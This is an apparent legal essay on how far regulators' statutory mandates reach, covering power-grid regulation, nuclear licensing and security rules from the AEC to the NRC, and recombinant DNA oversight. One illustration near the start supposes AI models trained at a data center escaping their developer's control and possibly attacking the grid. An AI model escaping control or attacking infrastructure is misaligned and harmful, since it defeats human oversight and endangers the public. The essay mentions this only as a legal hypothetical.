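After *Seven County*, FERC probably has no duty under NEPA to study the emissions of distant power plants. But the Court was interpreting NEPA, not the Natural Gas Act, and it did not decide whether FERC may consider those emissions when it judges public convenience and necessity. The decision also did not revive *Chevron*. The law firm Pillsbury saw no conflict with *Loper Bright*, and the distinction is fairly clear, because the scope of an environmental study involves judgments of fact and policy. Courts therefore give an agency considerable latitude in tracing a project's effects but none in deciding the purpose of its own statute.

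### Illustration: a data center and an escaped model

Suppose a company wants to connect a 1,000-megawatt data center to the grid and needs a power regulator's approval. The regulator's statute has the purposes Stewart found in the Federal Power Act and also imposes an express duty to keep the grid reliable. A campaign group asks the regulator to refuse because AI models trained at the site might escape their developer's control and cause a catastrophe.

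The regulator can consider whether there is enough generating capacity for the new load, whether other customers would end up paying for, say, $300 million of new lines and substations, and whether the grid would stay stable if the site suddenly switched off. If the problems were serious enough, it could attach conditions to the connection or refuse it.

Some consequences of an AI accident would also count. If the developer or the government shut the site down after losing control of a model, the grid would lose 1,000 megawatts of demand within moments, and other customers might have to pay for unused equipment. The regulator could require the site to reduce its load gradually wherever possible and to post a deposit against the cost of the equipment. Much as when it disallows back pay, the regulator would deal with the effect on customers and leave the underlying conduct to someone else.

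The regulator could not count the deaths, the wider economic damage or the loss of human control in themselves. These harms might be far worse than a blackout, but they do not affect the supply or price of electricity. Refusing the connection because of them would treat restricting AI training as a goal in itself, and the FPC could not treat even ending job discrimination that way, although federal law already prohibited such discrimination.

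The campaigners' best argument would be that an escaped model might attack the grid. That would threaten reliability, which is a kind of harm the regulator can consider. Its uncertainty should not automatically rule it out, because Powell's complaint about speculative costs concerned rates, where a regulator needs a figure, and *Udall* required the FPC to consider forecasts decades ahead. But the regulator would need evidence that connecting this particular site made an attack more likely. Refusal would achieve little if the company could train the same model on another grid, and better security for the grid's control systems would help against any attacker. The argument would therefore support grid security rules much more strongly than refusing the connection.

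### How broadly to state a purpose

The strongest objection to the test is that a judge can change the answer by describing the statute's purpose more broadly or more narrowly. In the FPC's own cases, the justices described the purpose in different ways. In *Gulf States*, Powell thought section 204 existed to prevent unsound financing, while Blackmun described the Act as an attempt to curb abusive practices by utility companies. Three years later Stewart wrote that the Act's principal purpose was plentiful energy at reasonable prices. On Blackmun's description, a monopoly utility that refused to hire Black workers might well be engaging in an abusive practice. In the data center example, loss of control over AI falls outside a statute meant to provide reliable electricity, but perhaps within one meant to protect a society that depends on electricity.

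A statement of purpose has to fit what Congress enacted. Blackmun could cite the history of the power trusts and a provision, section 10(h), that forbade agreements to restrain trade in electricity. Stewart looked for similar support for an anti-discrimination purpose and found none. The FPC had powers over matters such as rates, accounts, securities and dams, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the FPC's staff were specialists in producing and distributing gas and power. A proposed purpose is probably too broad if it would give an agency work that it has no suitable powers to do or that Congress assigned to someone else. The Supreme Court of Canada used a similar approach in *ATCO Gas* (2006) to limit the powers of an Alberta utility regulator.

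This reply leaves some discretion. *Gulf States* divided the Court because the statute gave support to both sides, and McGowan conceded that the line "may well be difficult to draw on occasion". Loss of control over AI is an easier case, because bringing it within an electricity statute would require a provision about what customers do with the power after they buy it, and few such statutes are likely to have one.

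## Nuclear safety and the dangers left outside the regulator's duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 plainly covered disasters, whereas the NAACP had to stretch the energy statutes to cover job discrimination. Until 1954 only the federal government could own nuclear reactors. The Act let private companies build and run them under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was also supposed to promote the new industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

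The Act's safety tests are very general. The Commission may not license a reactor if it thinks the license would be "inimical" to "the common defense and security" or to "the health and ...". Before a reactor starts operating, the Commission must also find that the reactor will give the public's health and safety "adequate protection". Congress did not define health or safety, and it defined the common defense and security only as that of the United States. In *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, a 1960 D.C. Circuit case about a reactor permit, nobody questioned that "adequate protection" meant much the same as the AEC's own phrase, "without undue risk". The same court held in 1987, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, that adequate protection need not mean perfect safety. It also held that the NRC could not consider costs when deciding what protection was adequate,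 but could consider them when deciding whether to demand more.

These phrases plainly covered meltdowns and mass casualties, though none of them names either. A 1946 Senate report had justified the government's monopoly partly by citing the "serious hazards to public health and safety" of producing nuclear material, including explosion and radioactivity. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson scheme, which combined $60 million of private insurance for each reactor with a government indemnity of $500 million. The court disputes were therefore about which causes of a disaster the Commission had to examine, and when.

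### A fast reactor near Detroit

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build an experimental reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. It was a breeder, which turns the common form of uranium into plutonium and so makes more fuel than it burns. The design included eight safety rods that would drop into the reactor in an emergency and a steel shell that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT. The Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisers were noncommittal at best about the reactor's safety. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, on condition that the company prove the finished reactor safe before running it.

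Three labor unions objected. The AEC admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it had "reasonable assurance" that research would settle the question before the reactor was ready. The D.C. Circuit set the permit aside because it thought the Act required a full safety finding before construction.

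In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), seven justices reinstated the permit. Justice Brennan found that the licensing sections did not specify how certain the AEC had to be at the construction stage. He observed that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve a problem during construction that had looked insoluble on paper. He gave the AEC's reading the respect that courts customarily gave to officials who were putting a new statute into effect. He also gave weight to the fact that Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had watched the AEC use this two-step procedure for years without suggesting a change.

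Brennan held that the Act permitted but did not require the AEC to wait. He treated the later safety finding as compulsory, and the government and the company both conceded that the AEC could give no weight to the money already spent when making it. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe this would work in practice. Once millions had been spent on a reactor, he wrote, the momentum would be on the applicant's side, since no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". He called the majority's reading "a light-hearted approach" to the most dangerous process ever conceived.

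The reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Both sides could cite the accident in their favor, since the fission products stayed inside the plant and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped, but the full review on which Brennan relied had missed the defect. The NRC still uses the two-step procedure. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety evaluation for the construction permit of another sodium-cooled fast reactor, which TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming.

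*Loper Bright* probably weakens *Power Reactor* less than one might expect. Courts may still give weight to a reading that an agency adopted when the statute was new and has kept since, and they must respect discretion that Congress expressly granted. The Supreme Court's examples of such grants include a 1974 nuclear safety law that leaves the NRC to define a "substantial safety hazard".

### Cuban bombs and warm river water

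In the mid-1960s Florida Power & Light planned two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who argued his own case, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to consider whether Cuba might bomb them during their expected working life, from 1970 to 2011. The AEC refused to hear evidence on the question. In 1967 it also adopted a rule that applicants did not have to design reactors to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. It argued that a power company could not predict a foreign enemy's weapons or build against all of them, that defending the country was the military's job, and that much of the relevant information was secret.

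In *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit upheld both the permits and the rule. Judge McGowan, who wrote the court's job-discrimination opinion seven years later, thought the Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency. In his view, Congress meant the common defense and security to cover such things as keeping nuclear material available to the armed forces and away from thieves and spies, and health and safety to cover mainly industrial accidents. A company therefore had to prove its plant safe against its own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might use in 1984.

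Siegel's main evidence of what Congress intended was the Price-Anderson insurance scheme. It excluded acts of war, but a committee report had suggested that it would cover other sabotage, so someone in Congress had clearly thought about deliberate attacks. McGowan replied that the government's choice of what to insure was weak evidence of what the AEC had to examine in a license hearing.

McGowan found that the Act did not require the AEC to consider enemy attack, but he did not hold that the AEC would have exceeded its powers by demanding thicker walls. He also relied on Congress's aim of creating a civilian nuclear industry, and accepted the AEC's view that making every plant withstand an enemy's weapons would "stifle utterly" the industry's development. When a statute has two purposes, interpreting its safety mandate in light of both can narrow the mandate as well as widen it.

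Five months later another appeals court took a stricter view of the AEC's authority in a case about a less serious danger, heat. The Vermont Yankee plant would take cooling water from the Connecticut River and return it warmer. New Hampshire, Vermont and Massachusetts offered evidence that the heat would lower the oxygen in the water, encourage foul-smelling algae, leave the river less able to absorb treated sewage and keep salmon from their spawning grounds. On the last day of the hearing the company announced that it would add cooling towers, but the AEC reviewed them only for their effect on radiation safety because it considered heat outside its jurisdiction.

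In the First Circuit's *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), Judge Coffin sympathized with the states. He described "a serious gap" between modern dangers and the law's protection against them, and he conceded that the ordinary meaning of "health" would cover some of the damage. But he concluded that Congress had confined the AEC to radiation hazards. The lawmakers of 1946 had been concerned with dangers from nuclear materials, a 1959 amendment referred expressly to "radiation hazards", and the AEC had consistently read the Act this way with the Joint Committee's knowledge. Congress had also considered several bills on heated water without passing them. Coffin thought this removed any doubt, although the Supreme Court had given failed bills almost no weight seven months earlier in *Southwestern Cable*.

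Coffin therefore concluded that the Act required the narrow reading. Even if the AEC had wanted to require cooling towers to protect the salmon, it would have had no power to do so. He affirmed "with regret" and left Congress to decide which agency should deal with the problem.

The AEC changed course on heated water only after Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act. In 1971, a court held that the agency was violating that statute by refusing to review nonradiological damage for itself, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Comm., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1971). A year later, Congress changed the limits of the agency's duties and left water-quality standards to the Environmental Protection Agency and the states.

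The regulator changed its policy on attacks without Congress, under the same phrases the AEC had relied on to turn Siegel away. From 1977 the NRC required each plant to defend against a "design basis threat", which specifies the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. In 1993 a truck bomb exploded at the World Trade Center, and an intruder drove his car into the turbine building at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat the next year but kept the 1967 rule, so plants had to repel saboteurs up to a certain strength, and the armed forces were responsible for anything stronger.

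### Terrorism after 2001

Three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) applied to store used fuel in up to 140 steel-and-concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, asked the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. It separately asked for a review of security at the whole plant before licensing continued. The NRC refused both requests.

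In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), Mothers for Peace lost under the Atomic Energy Act but won under NEPA. Judge Thomas held that the Act did not entitle the group to a hearing on security rules for the whole plant in a case about one storage site. The group could have petitioned the NRC for new rules but had not. The general duty to protect the public allowed it to request those rules but did not require the NRC to grant the request.

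The NRC gave four reasons for leaving terrorism out of its environmental studies: an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, its probability was impossible to calculate, NEPA no longer required worst-case analysis, and public proceedings were unsuitable for handling secret information. Thomas rejected all four. He could not see how the agency could call an attack "remote and highly speculative" while conducting a "top to bottom" security review because of the danger. He distinguished a request to study the likely range of damage from a demand for worst-case analysis, and he said secrecy might justify a different procedure but did not excuse the agency from doing the study.

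His answer about probability applies to many rare disasters. Without estimating the chance of an attack, analysts can study likely weapons, a plant's weak points and the radiation that might escape. They can also calculate how likely an attack must be to justify a defense. Suppose a successful attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and a stronger wall costing $1 million a year would prevent it. The wall pays for itself if the annual chance of such an attack is above 1 in 10,000. The NRC would then only need to judge whether the chance was above that figure, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

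Three years later, in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), the Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before extending its license by twenty years. Judge Roth required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the license and the harm. An attack could succeed only if a criminal chose to carry it out and every agency responsible for stopping him failed, and the NRC had no authority over the airspace. She also accepted the NRC's finding that sabotage would release no more radiation than the severe accidents it had already studied. New Jersey had offered no evidence against that finding.

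Within two weeks, Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a split between the circuits. The facts may explain part of the difference, since a new storage site adds a target while a renewed license keeps an existing one. Roth's argument about duplication seems stronger than her argument about causation. The NRC cannot stop an aircraft, but it decides how well a reactor building must withstand the impact. Even so, *Seven County* has since moved NEPA law in her direction.

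PG&E had asked the Supreme Court to review the California ruling. The Justice Department's brief in *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace* opposed the request, and the Court declined it in 2007. The ruling changed little at Diablo Canyon, where the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment and again found no significant impact. Mothers for Peace then sought access to the sensitive security information in a closed hearing, but lost in the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). The Ninth Circuit's *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016) found that the Navy had met the same duty to study terrorism when it planned to redevelop a site in downtown San Diego. Outside the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, the NRC continued to leave terrorism out of its environmental studies.

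### The 2005 statute

In section 651 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a public rulemaking within eighteen months. The NRC had to consider twelve matters, including the events of 11 September, suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, help from several insiders, cyber threats, and threats from the water and the air. A neighboring provision required the NRC to test each plant's security with mock attacks at least once every three years.

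The NRC's rule, published in March 2007, added cyber attacks and bombs carried by boat but left out aircraft. The NRC argued that the armed forces and aviation agencies were responsible for stopping a hijacked plane and that a private guard force could not shoot one down. It had already ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, whatever caused them. It also rejected a petition from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California group, to surround reactors with steel beams and cables that would break up an aircraft before it hit.

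The rule rested on what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The obvious objection is that terrorists could attack in greater numbers than a power company's guards can handle. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the NRC had removed some weapons from its staff's draft of the threat plants must defend against after the industry objected. The office thought this made it appear that the NRC had based the threat on what the industry found feasible.

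The consumer group Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace challenged the rule's omission of aircraft. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) because Congress had told the NRC to consider threats from the air, and the NRC had done so and explained why it thought existing measures gave adequate protection. A month before the decision, the NRC had separately required designers of new reactors to show that the fuel would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact after a large airliner struck. It classed this requirement as a precaution beyond adequate protection and did not apply it to plants already running.

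Before 2005 the NRC had raised the level of attack that plants must be able to repel, but it did so through orders to plants, without a public rulemaking. The statute required it to revisit the subject in a rulemaking by a deadline, take comments and explain what it left out. But the NRC still decided how many attackers a plant must repel and with what weapons, and it kept those details secret. The mock attacks were a more certain gain for the public, because Congress required them and set how often the NRC must hold them.

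### The ADVANCE Act and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress next changed how the NRC describes its job. In July 2024, President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a package of measures to speed up the licensing of new reactors. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would be efficient and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The old statement centered on "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". In the version the commissioners adopted in January 2025, the NRC protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

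The new statement changes the NRC's tone more than its legal duties. Congress required the statement to remain consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, including its requirement of adequate protection, and left the licensing tests unchanged. The NRC still cannot cite efficiency to license a reactor it considers inadequately safe. But the tests leave so much to the commissioners' judgment that a change in their priorities can affect decisions even if the tests stay the same. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the law requiring the statement would weaken safety oversight in the name of efficiency.

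President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He complained that the NRC guarded against remote risks without properly considering the drawbacks of such caution. The order set an eighteen-month limit for decisions on new reactors and directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations, with proposals due in February and final rules in November 2026. In June 2025 he dismissed NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

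The order also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, under which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. At the usual estimate of about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a dose of 1 millisievert to each of a million people would eventually cause about 50 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, it would cause none. "Adequate protection" could therefore mean very different limits depending on the model, and the Act does not specify which model to use.

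A second order issued the same day bypassed the NRC by setting a goal of starting at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026 under the authority of the Department of Energy, which can approve certain reactors without an NRC license. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety and security requirements for these reactors without making them public. A safety mandate covers only the activities its regulator oversees, and here the president could shift some of them to another agency.

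### Whether general words are enough

Supporters of a general safety mandate can point to the NRC's record of using its "adequate protection" standard against dangers that nobody had listed in 1954. After a tsunami disabled the Fukushima reactors in Japan in 2011, the NRC relied on that standard to order American plants to prepare for losing all their normal power and cooling at once. A list of dangers written in 1954 would have omitted cyber attacks and might well have omitted terrorism.

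That record also depended on the rest of the Act. Nobody could run a commercial reactor without a license, applicants had to prove their reactors safe, and Congress already had a large release of radiation in mind. The NRC could therefore use the Act's general words to address new causes of a disaster Congress had foreseen, but the AEC could not use them to address a different kind of harm, as New Hampshire's case showed.

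Courts could still read even the Atomic Energy Act's broad terms narrowly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, held that the Act's licensing provisions did not authorize the NRC to approve private storage of used fuel away from reactors. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2025 without deciding whether the NRC has that authority, because the challengers had not been parties to the NRC's proceeding and so could not sue.

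The more serious weakness is that a regulator may choose not to use a power it has, as the FCC did with radio formats in *WNCN*. In January 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3–2 to drop the agency's own proposed requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes predicted by newer studies. The majority thought the NRC could deal with those hazards plant by plant. Reasonable people could disagree about that judgment, but "adequate protection" was broad enough to allow either outcome.

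Naming a risk in a statute solves only part of this problem. Congress named air attacks in 2005, and the NRC lawfully left them out of the threat that plants must defend against. A legislature that wants a particular precaution has to require it, as Congress did with the mock attacks. The drawback is that a specific requirement can remain in force after it stops being useful. If Congress had ordered every plant to put up the steel beams, plant owners would still be maintaining them today, whether or not the beams were any use against a small drone.

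## Recombinant DNA research and a feared danger no statute clearly covered

Congress had put commercial reactors under a licensing agency before anyone had built one. When biologists began to worry about genetic engineering in 1973, no agency had comparable power over their laboratories. Biologists had learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and to join pieces from different species. Researchers could put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copied the foreign genes every time it divided. Most used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. If a strain carrying genes for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumor virus escaped from a laboratory, it might spread from person to person, and nobody could undo the release.

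### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

After a conference in New Hampshire in July 1973, scientists in the field themselves asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger of recombinant DNA research. A year later, the academy's committee called for a worldwide pause on experiments that would give bacteria new drug resistance or toxins, or insert DNA from animal tumor viruses into them. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, to decide what could resume. The academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out their recommendations, which matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk.

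The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous, along with any deliberate release of engineered organisms. For the rest they set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to sealed cabinets, airlocks and compulsory showers at P4. They also required weakened bacteria. For the riskier permitted experiments, the bacteria had to be weak enough that fewer than one in 100 million of the engineered DNA molecules would survive outside the laboratory. One such strain could not build its cell wall without help and died on contact with bile, so it could not survive in the gut.

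The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. NIH was not a regulator, but it could attach conditions to its grants and withdraw the money from anyone who broke them. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to start the debate, called this "a powerful sanction" in a 1977 speech. But she thought that privately funded work urgently needed enforceable rules, and that NIH lacked the authority to enforce them and, as a sponsor of the research, was not the right body to do so.

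The government tried to use patents as a substitute. In January 1977 the Patent Office offered faster handling to inventors who declared that they had followed the guidelines. But it excused departures that an inventor thought necessary to protect trade secrets, and it suspended most of the offer in March after complaints in Congress, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977).

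### The review of 1977

A federal interagency committee under Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, began looking in November 1976 for a way to extend the guidelines to everyone. Its lawyers asked whether existing law could impose four requirements on all recombinant DNA research: review by a local safety committee, compliance with the containment rules, registration of each project, and enforcement through inspections and penalties. The committee's interim report of March 1977, reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), concentrated on four statutes.

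The Occupational Safety and Health Act looked promising but had gaps. It required employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious injury, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could inspect laboratories and punish violations. But the Act did not bind state governments unless they agreed, and only 24 had, so it did not cover state universities in the other 26. It also left out scientists who worked for themselves. Nobody had yet observed the feared danger, so it was hard to call it a recognized hazard. OSHA could have avoided that problem by adopting the NIH guidelines as formal standards, but the guidelines banned some experiments, and OSHA had never banned an activity.

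The Toxic Substances Control Act had taken effect only that January. Section 6 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict or ban a chemical that presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", and NIH's scientists agreed that DNA would usually count as a chemical. It was less clear whether a laboratory experiment counted as manufacturing one. Section 5 required manufacturers to notify the EPA of new chemicals but exempted small quantities made solely for scientific experiments. The lawyers inferred from this exemption that experiments otherwise counted as manufacturing. But the exemption also ruled out registration, which the committee considered essential, because the EPA could hardly use section 6 to demand the notice that section 5 excused.

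The Hazardous Materials Transportation Act covered packaging, labels and shipping. It could require a courier to carry a flask of bacteria safely, but it did not cover laboratory work done before the flask was sealed.

That left section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which lets the health secretary issue whatever rules "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. Two environmental groups had already urged the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to use it. The *Petition of Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. and Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1976) asked HEW to immediately make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone, and then to hold hearings on whether the research should go ahead at all.

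The petitioners based their argument on HEW's own regulations, which defined a communicable disease as an illness caused by "an infectious agent or its toxic product", whether it came from people, animals, plants or the surroundings. Recombinant research might create new infectious agents or make old ones more virulent. HEW already used section 361 to regulate the shipping of such organisms, and the petitioners thought that research and commercial use exposed the public to more danger than shipping did. They also saw little reason why an experiment considered too hazardous for a university with an NIH grant should be lawful for a drug company.

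The committee replied that HEW would need a reasonable basis for concluding that the products of *all* recombinant DNA research might cause human disease and might spread. Many experiments involved genes from yeast or fruit flies that no one thought infectious. Section 361 also did not protect plants, animals or the wider environment. The petitioners had a stronger claim than this reply suggests, because HEW could have regulated only the experiments with viruses and toxins. HEW had used section 361 in 1975 to ban the sale of small pet turtles, and a federal court in Louisiana upheld the ban in 1977, but by then doctors had seen children who caught salmonella from the turtles.

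The committee found existing authority that officials might stretch to cover most of the research, but it expected anyone they regulated that way to sue. Its lawyers agreed that the president could not fill the gap by executive order. They also discussed whether one agency could lend its powers to another so that a single body could run the whole system, but they could recall only one example, and Congress had specifically authorized it. In April 1977, Fredrickson told a Senate subcommittee that the full committee had agreed new legislation was required (*Summary Statement*, 1977).

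### The failed bills and the Coordinated Framework

The committee wanted a law that applied to anyone who produced or used recombinant DNA. Under it, the government would not have to prove that an experiment was harmful, or argue about where research ended and manufacturing began. HEW would license laboratories and register projects, using the NIH guidelines as its initial standards. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

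The Carter administration's bill, S. 1217, adopted most of this. Its definition of hazardous DNA included material in an unlicensed laboratory that was "not known not to pose a significant risk". The double negative put the burden of ignorance on the researcher, because material of unknown risk counted as hazardous. A rival bill from Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger would have made laboratories pay for any injury their work caused, even if they had not been careless. The interagency committee feared that no one would insure the laboratories.

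The bills also differed on how to treat state and local rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already set its own rules after a citizens' board studied the subject, and many scientists feared that controls would vary from place to place. S. 1217 would have overridden local law unless it was at least as strict as the federal standard.

Scientific opinion shifted while Congress debated. At a meeting of about fifty specialists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, researchers described tests on human volunteers suggesting that the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory. According to the journalist Walter Sullivan, Fredrickson reported the specialists' unanimous view that inserting DNA could not turn the strain into an epidemic pathogen. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had rewritten S. 1217 to give the power to a new commission, withdrew his support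 for the bill that September. A House bill got through committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote.

*Mack v. Califano* (1978), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows how far the mood had changed. A resident of Frederick, Maryland, tried to stop NIH from putting the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria at nearby Fort Detrick. Counsel for the American Society for Microbiology told the court that the weight of scientific opinion now expected no harm to health or the environment from research that followed the guidelines. He also argued that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. The judge let the experiment proceed, and the researchers reported in 1979 that the virus was much less infectious in this form than in its natural form. NIH relaxed its guidelines several times over the next few years.

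By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products and release some of them outdoors. In response, the Reagan White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology (1986), which concluded that existing statutes were mostly sufficient. Agencies would regulate each product according to its use rather than the technique that produced it. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture would oversee plants and livestock, and the EPA would oversee microbial pesticides and, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, most other new microbes.

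The framework relied partly on the statute that the 1977 committee had found inadequate, but the two reviews covered different activities. A company selling a microbe is clearly manufacturing something, while a graduate student growing a few milliliters of it may not be. A decade of reassuring experience had also left agencies with less need to regulate everything. The framework left ordinary laboratory research largely under the existing guidelines, which NIH enforced through grants.

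### How much risk counts as significant

Even a regulator whose statute clearly covered laboratories would have had to show that there was a danger to regulate. The Supreme Court considered how much an agency must show in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case. Benzene, a solvent and a component of gasoline, causes leukemia. OSHA had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm at much higher levels but little at 10. It reasoned that because no one had found a safe level for a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

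The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for the plurality, relied on a general clause that defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He wrote that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. Before OSHA could issue a standard, it had to find that the workplace presented a significant risk and that the standard would reduce it.

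Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk. But if the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing 2 percent benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

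OSHA eventually met this test for benzene. It used deaths among workers who had made rubber film in Ohio to estimate that 45 years of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per thousand workers. It reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987.

Regulators had no victims of recombinant DNA research to count. Singer said in 1977 that scientists could not accurately describe either the probability or the nature of the "conjectured hazards". If scientists had thought there was a 5 percent chance that some experiment would create a bacterium able to spread between people, and that such a bacterium would kill 100,000, the expected toll would have been 5,000 deaths. The regulator would argue that a 5 percent chance of an epidemic is plainly a significant risk. The laboratory would answer that the organism was 95 percent likely to be harmless, so the regulator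 had not shown that a significant risk was more likely than not.

Stevens's examples don't settle that dispute. OSHA knew that benzene was hazardous and was uncertain only about the dose, but with an organism that no one has made, regulators can't separate doubt about the size of the risk from doubt about whether it exists. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the plurality had put the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers Congress meant to protect.

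The case bound only OSHA, and a differently worded clause might have allowed an agency to do more. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit had let the EPA reduce lead in gasoline under its power to regulate emissions that "will endanger" public health, without proof that lead from cars had already injured anyone. The word "endanger" mattered, as did the extensive evidence about lead.

The interagency committee had proposed that its new law protect every employee from "material impairment of health" over a working lifetime, language it took from the same Act that OSHA had invoked for benzene. The committee's bill would probably still have fared better, because its licensing rules applied to the technique whether or not anyone had shown a risk.

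### Section 361 after the eviction case

Section 361 got its hardest test in a dispute over evictions. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which exercises the power today, used it to halt evictions of tenants who could not pay rent because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency reasoned that people who lost their homes would move in with others or cross state lines and spread the virus. Congress extended the moratorium for one month. The CDC then renewed it several times on its own authority, the last time in August 2021 for counties with substantial or high transmission.

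In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to let a lower court's judgment against the moratorium take effect. Its unsigned opinion relied on the section's second sentence, which provides for "inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination", the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, and "other measures". The majority thought these examples showed that Congress had in mind measures that identify, isolate or destroy the disease itself, and that an eviction ban was much further removed from the disease. Applying the major questions doctrine, it also thought that such a broad power required clearer statutory language.

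Justice Breyer's dissent stressed the breadth of the provision's first sentence and of "other measures". He also thought the landlords' case too uncertain for the Court to decide in haste. The Court had acted on an emergency application, without full briefing or argument, so formally it only predicted that the landlords were almost certain to win.

The Environmental Defense Fund and Natural Resources Defense Council also quoted the second sentence in their 1976 petition, but they used ellipses to omit everything except inspection, disinfection and "other measures". Forty-five years later, the Court based its argument on the full list.

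A rule for laboratories should be easier to defend in court than an eviction ban. Inspecting a laboratory that holds a deadly virus, or making it sterilize its waste, closely resembles the listed examples. But the list refers to articles "found to be" infected or contaminated, and an organism that might turn out to be harmless does not obviously fit. Some judges would read the section even more narrowly. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for planes and trains, holding that "sanitation" meant cleaning things, though an appeals court later vacated her ruling because the requirement had expired.

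### Pathogen research and DNA synthesis in 2025 and 2026

Congress eventually passed laws on dangerous organisms, in response to misuse rather than accidents. In 1995 an Ohio man bought plague bacteria by mail order. The next year Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, it extended the controls to possession. Anyone who holds one of about sixty "select agents" and toxins must now register, submit to inspections and have staff cleared by the FBI, regardless of who funds the work.

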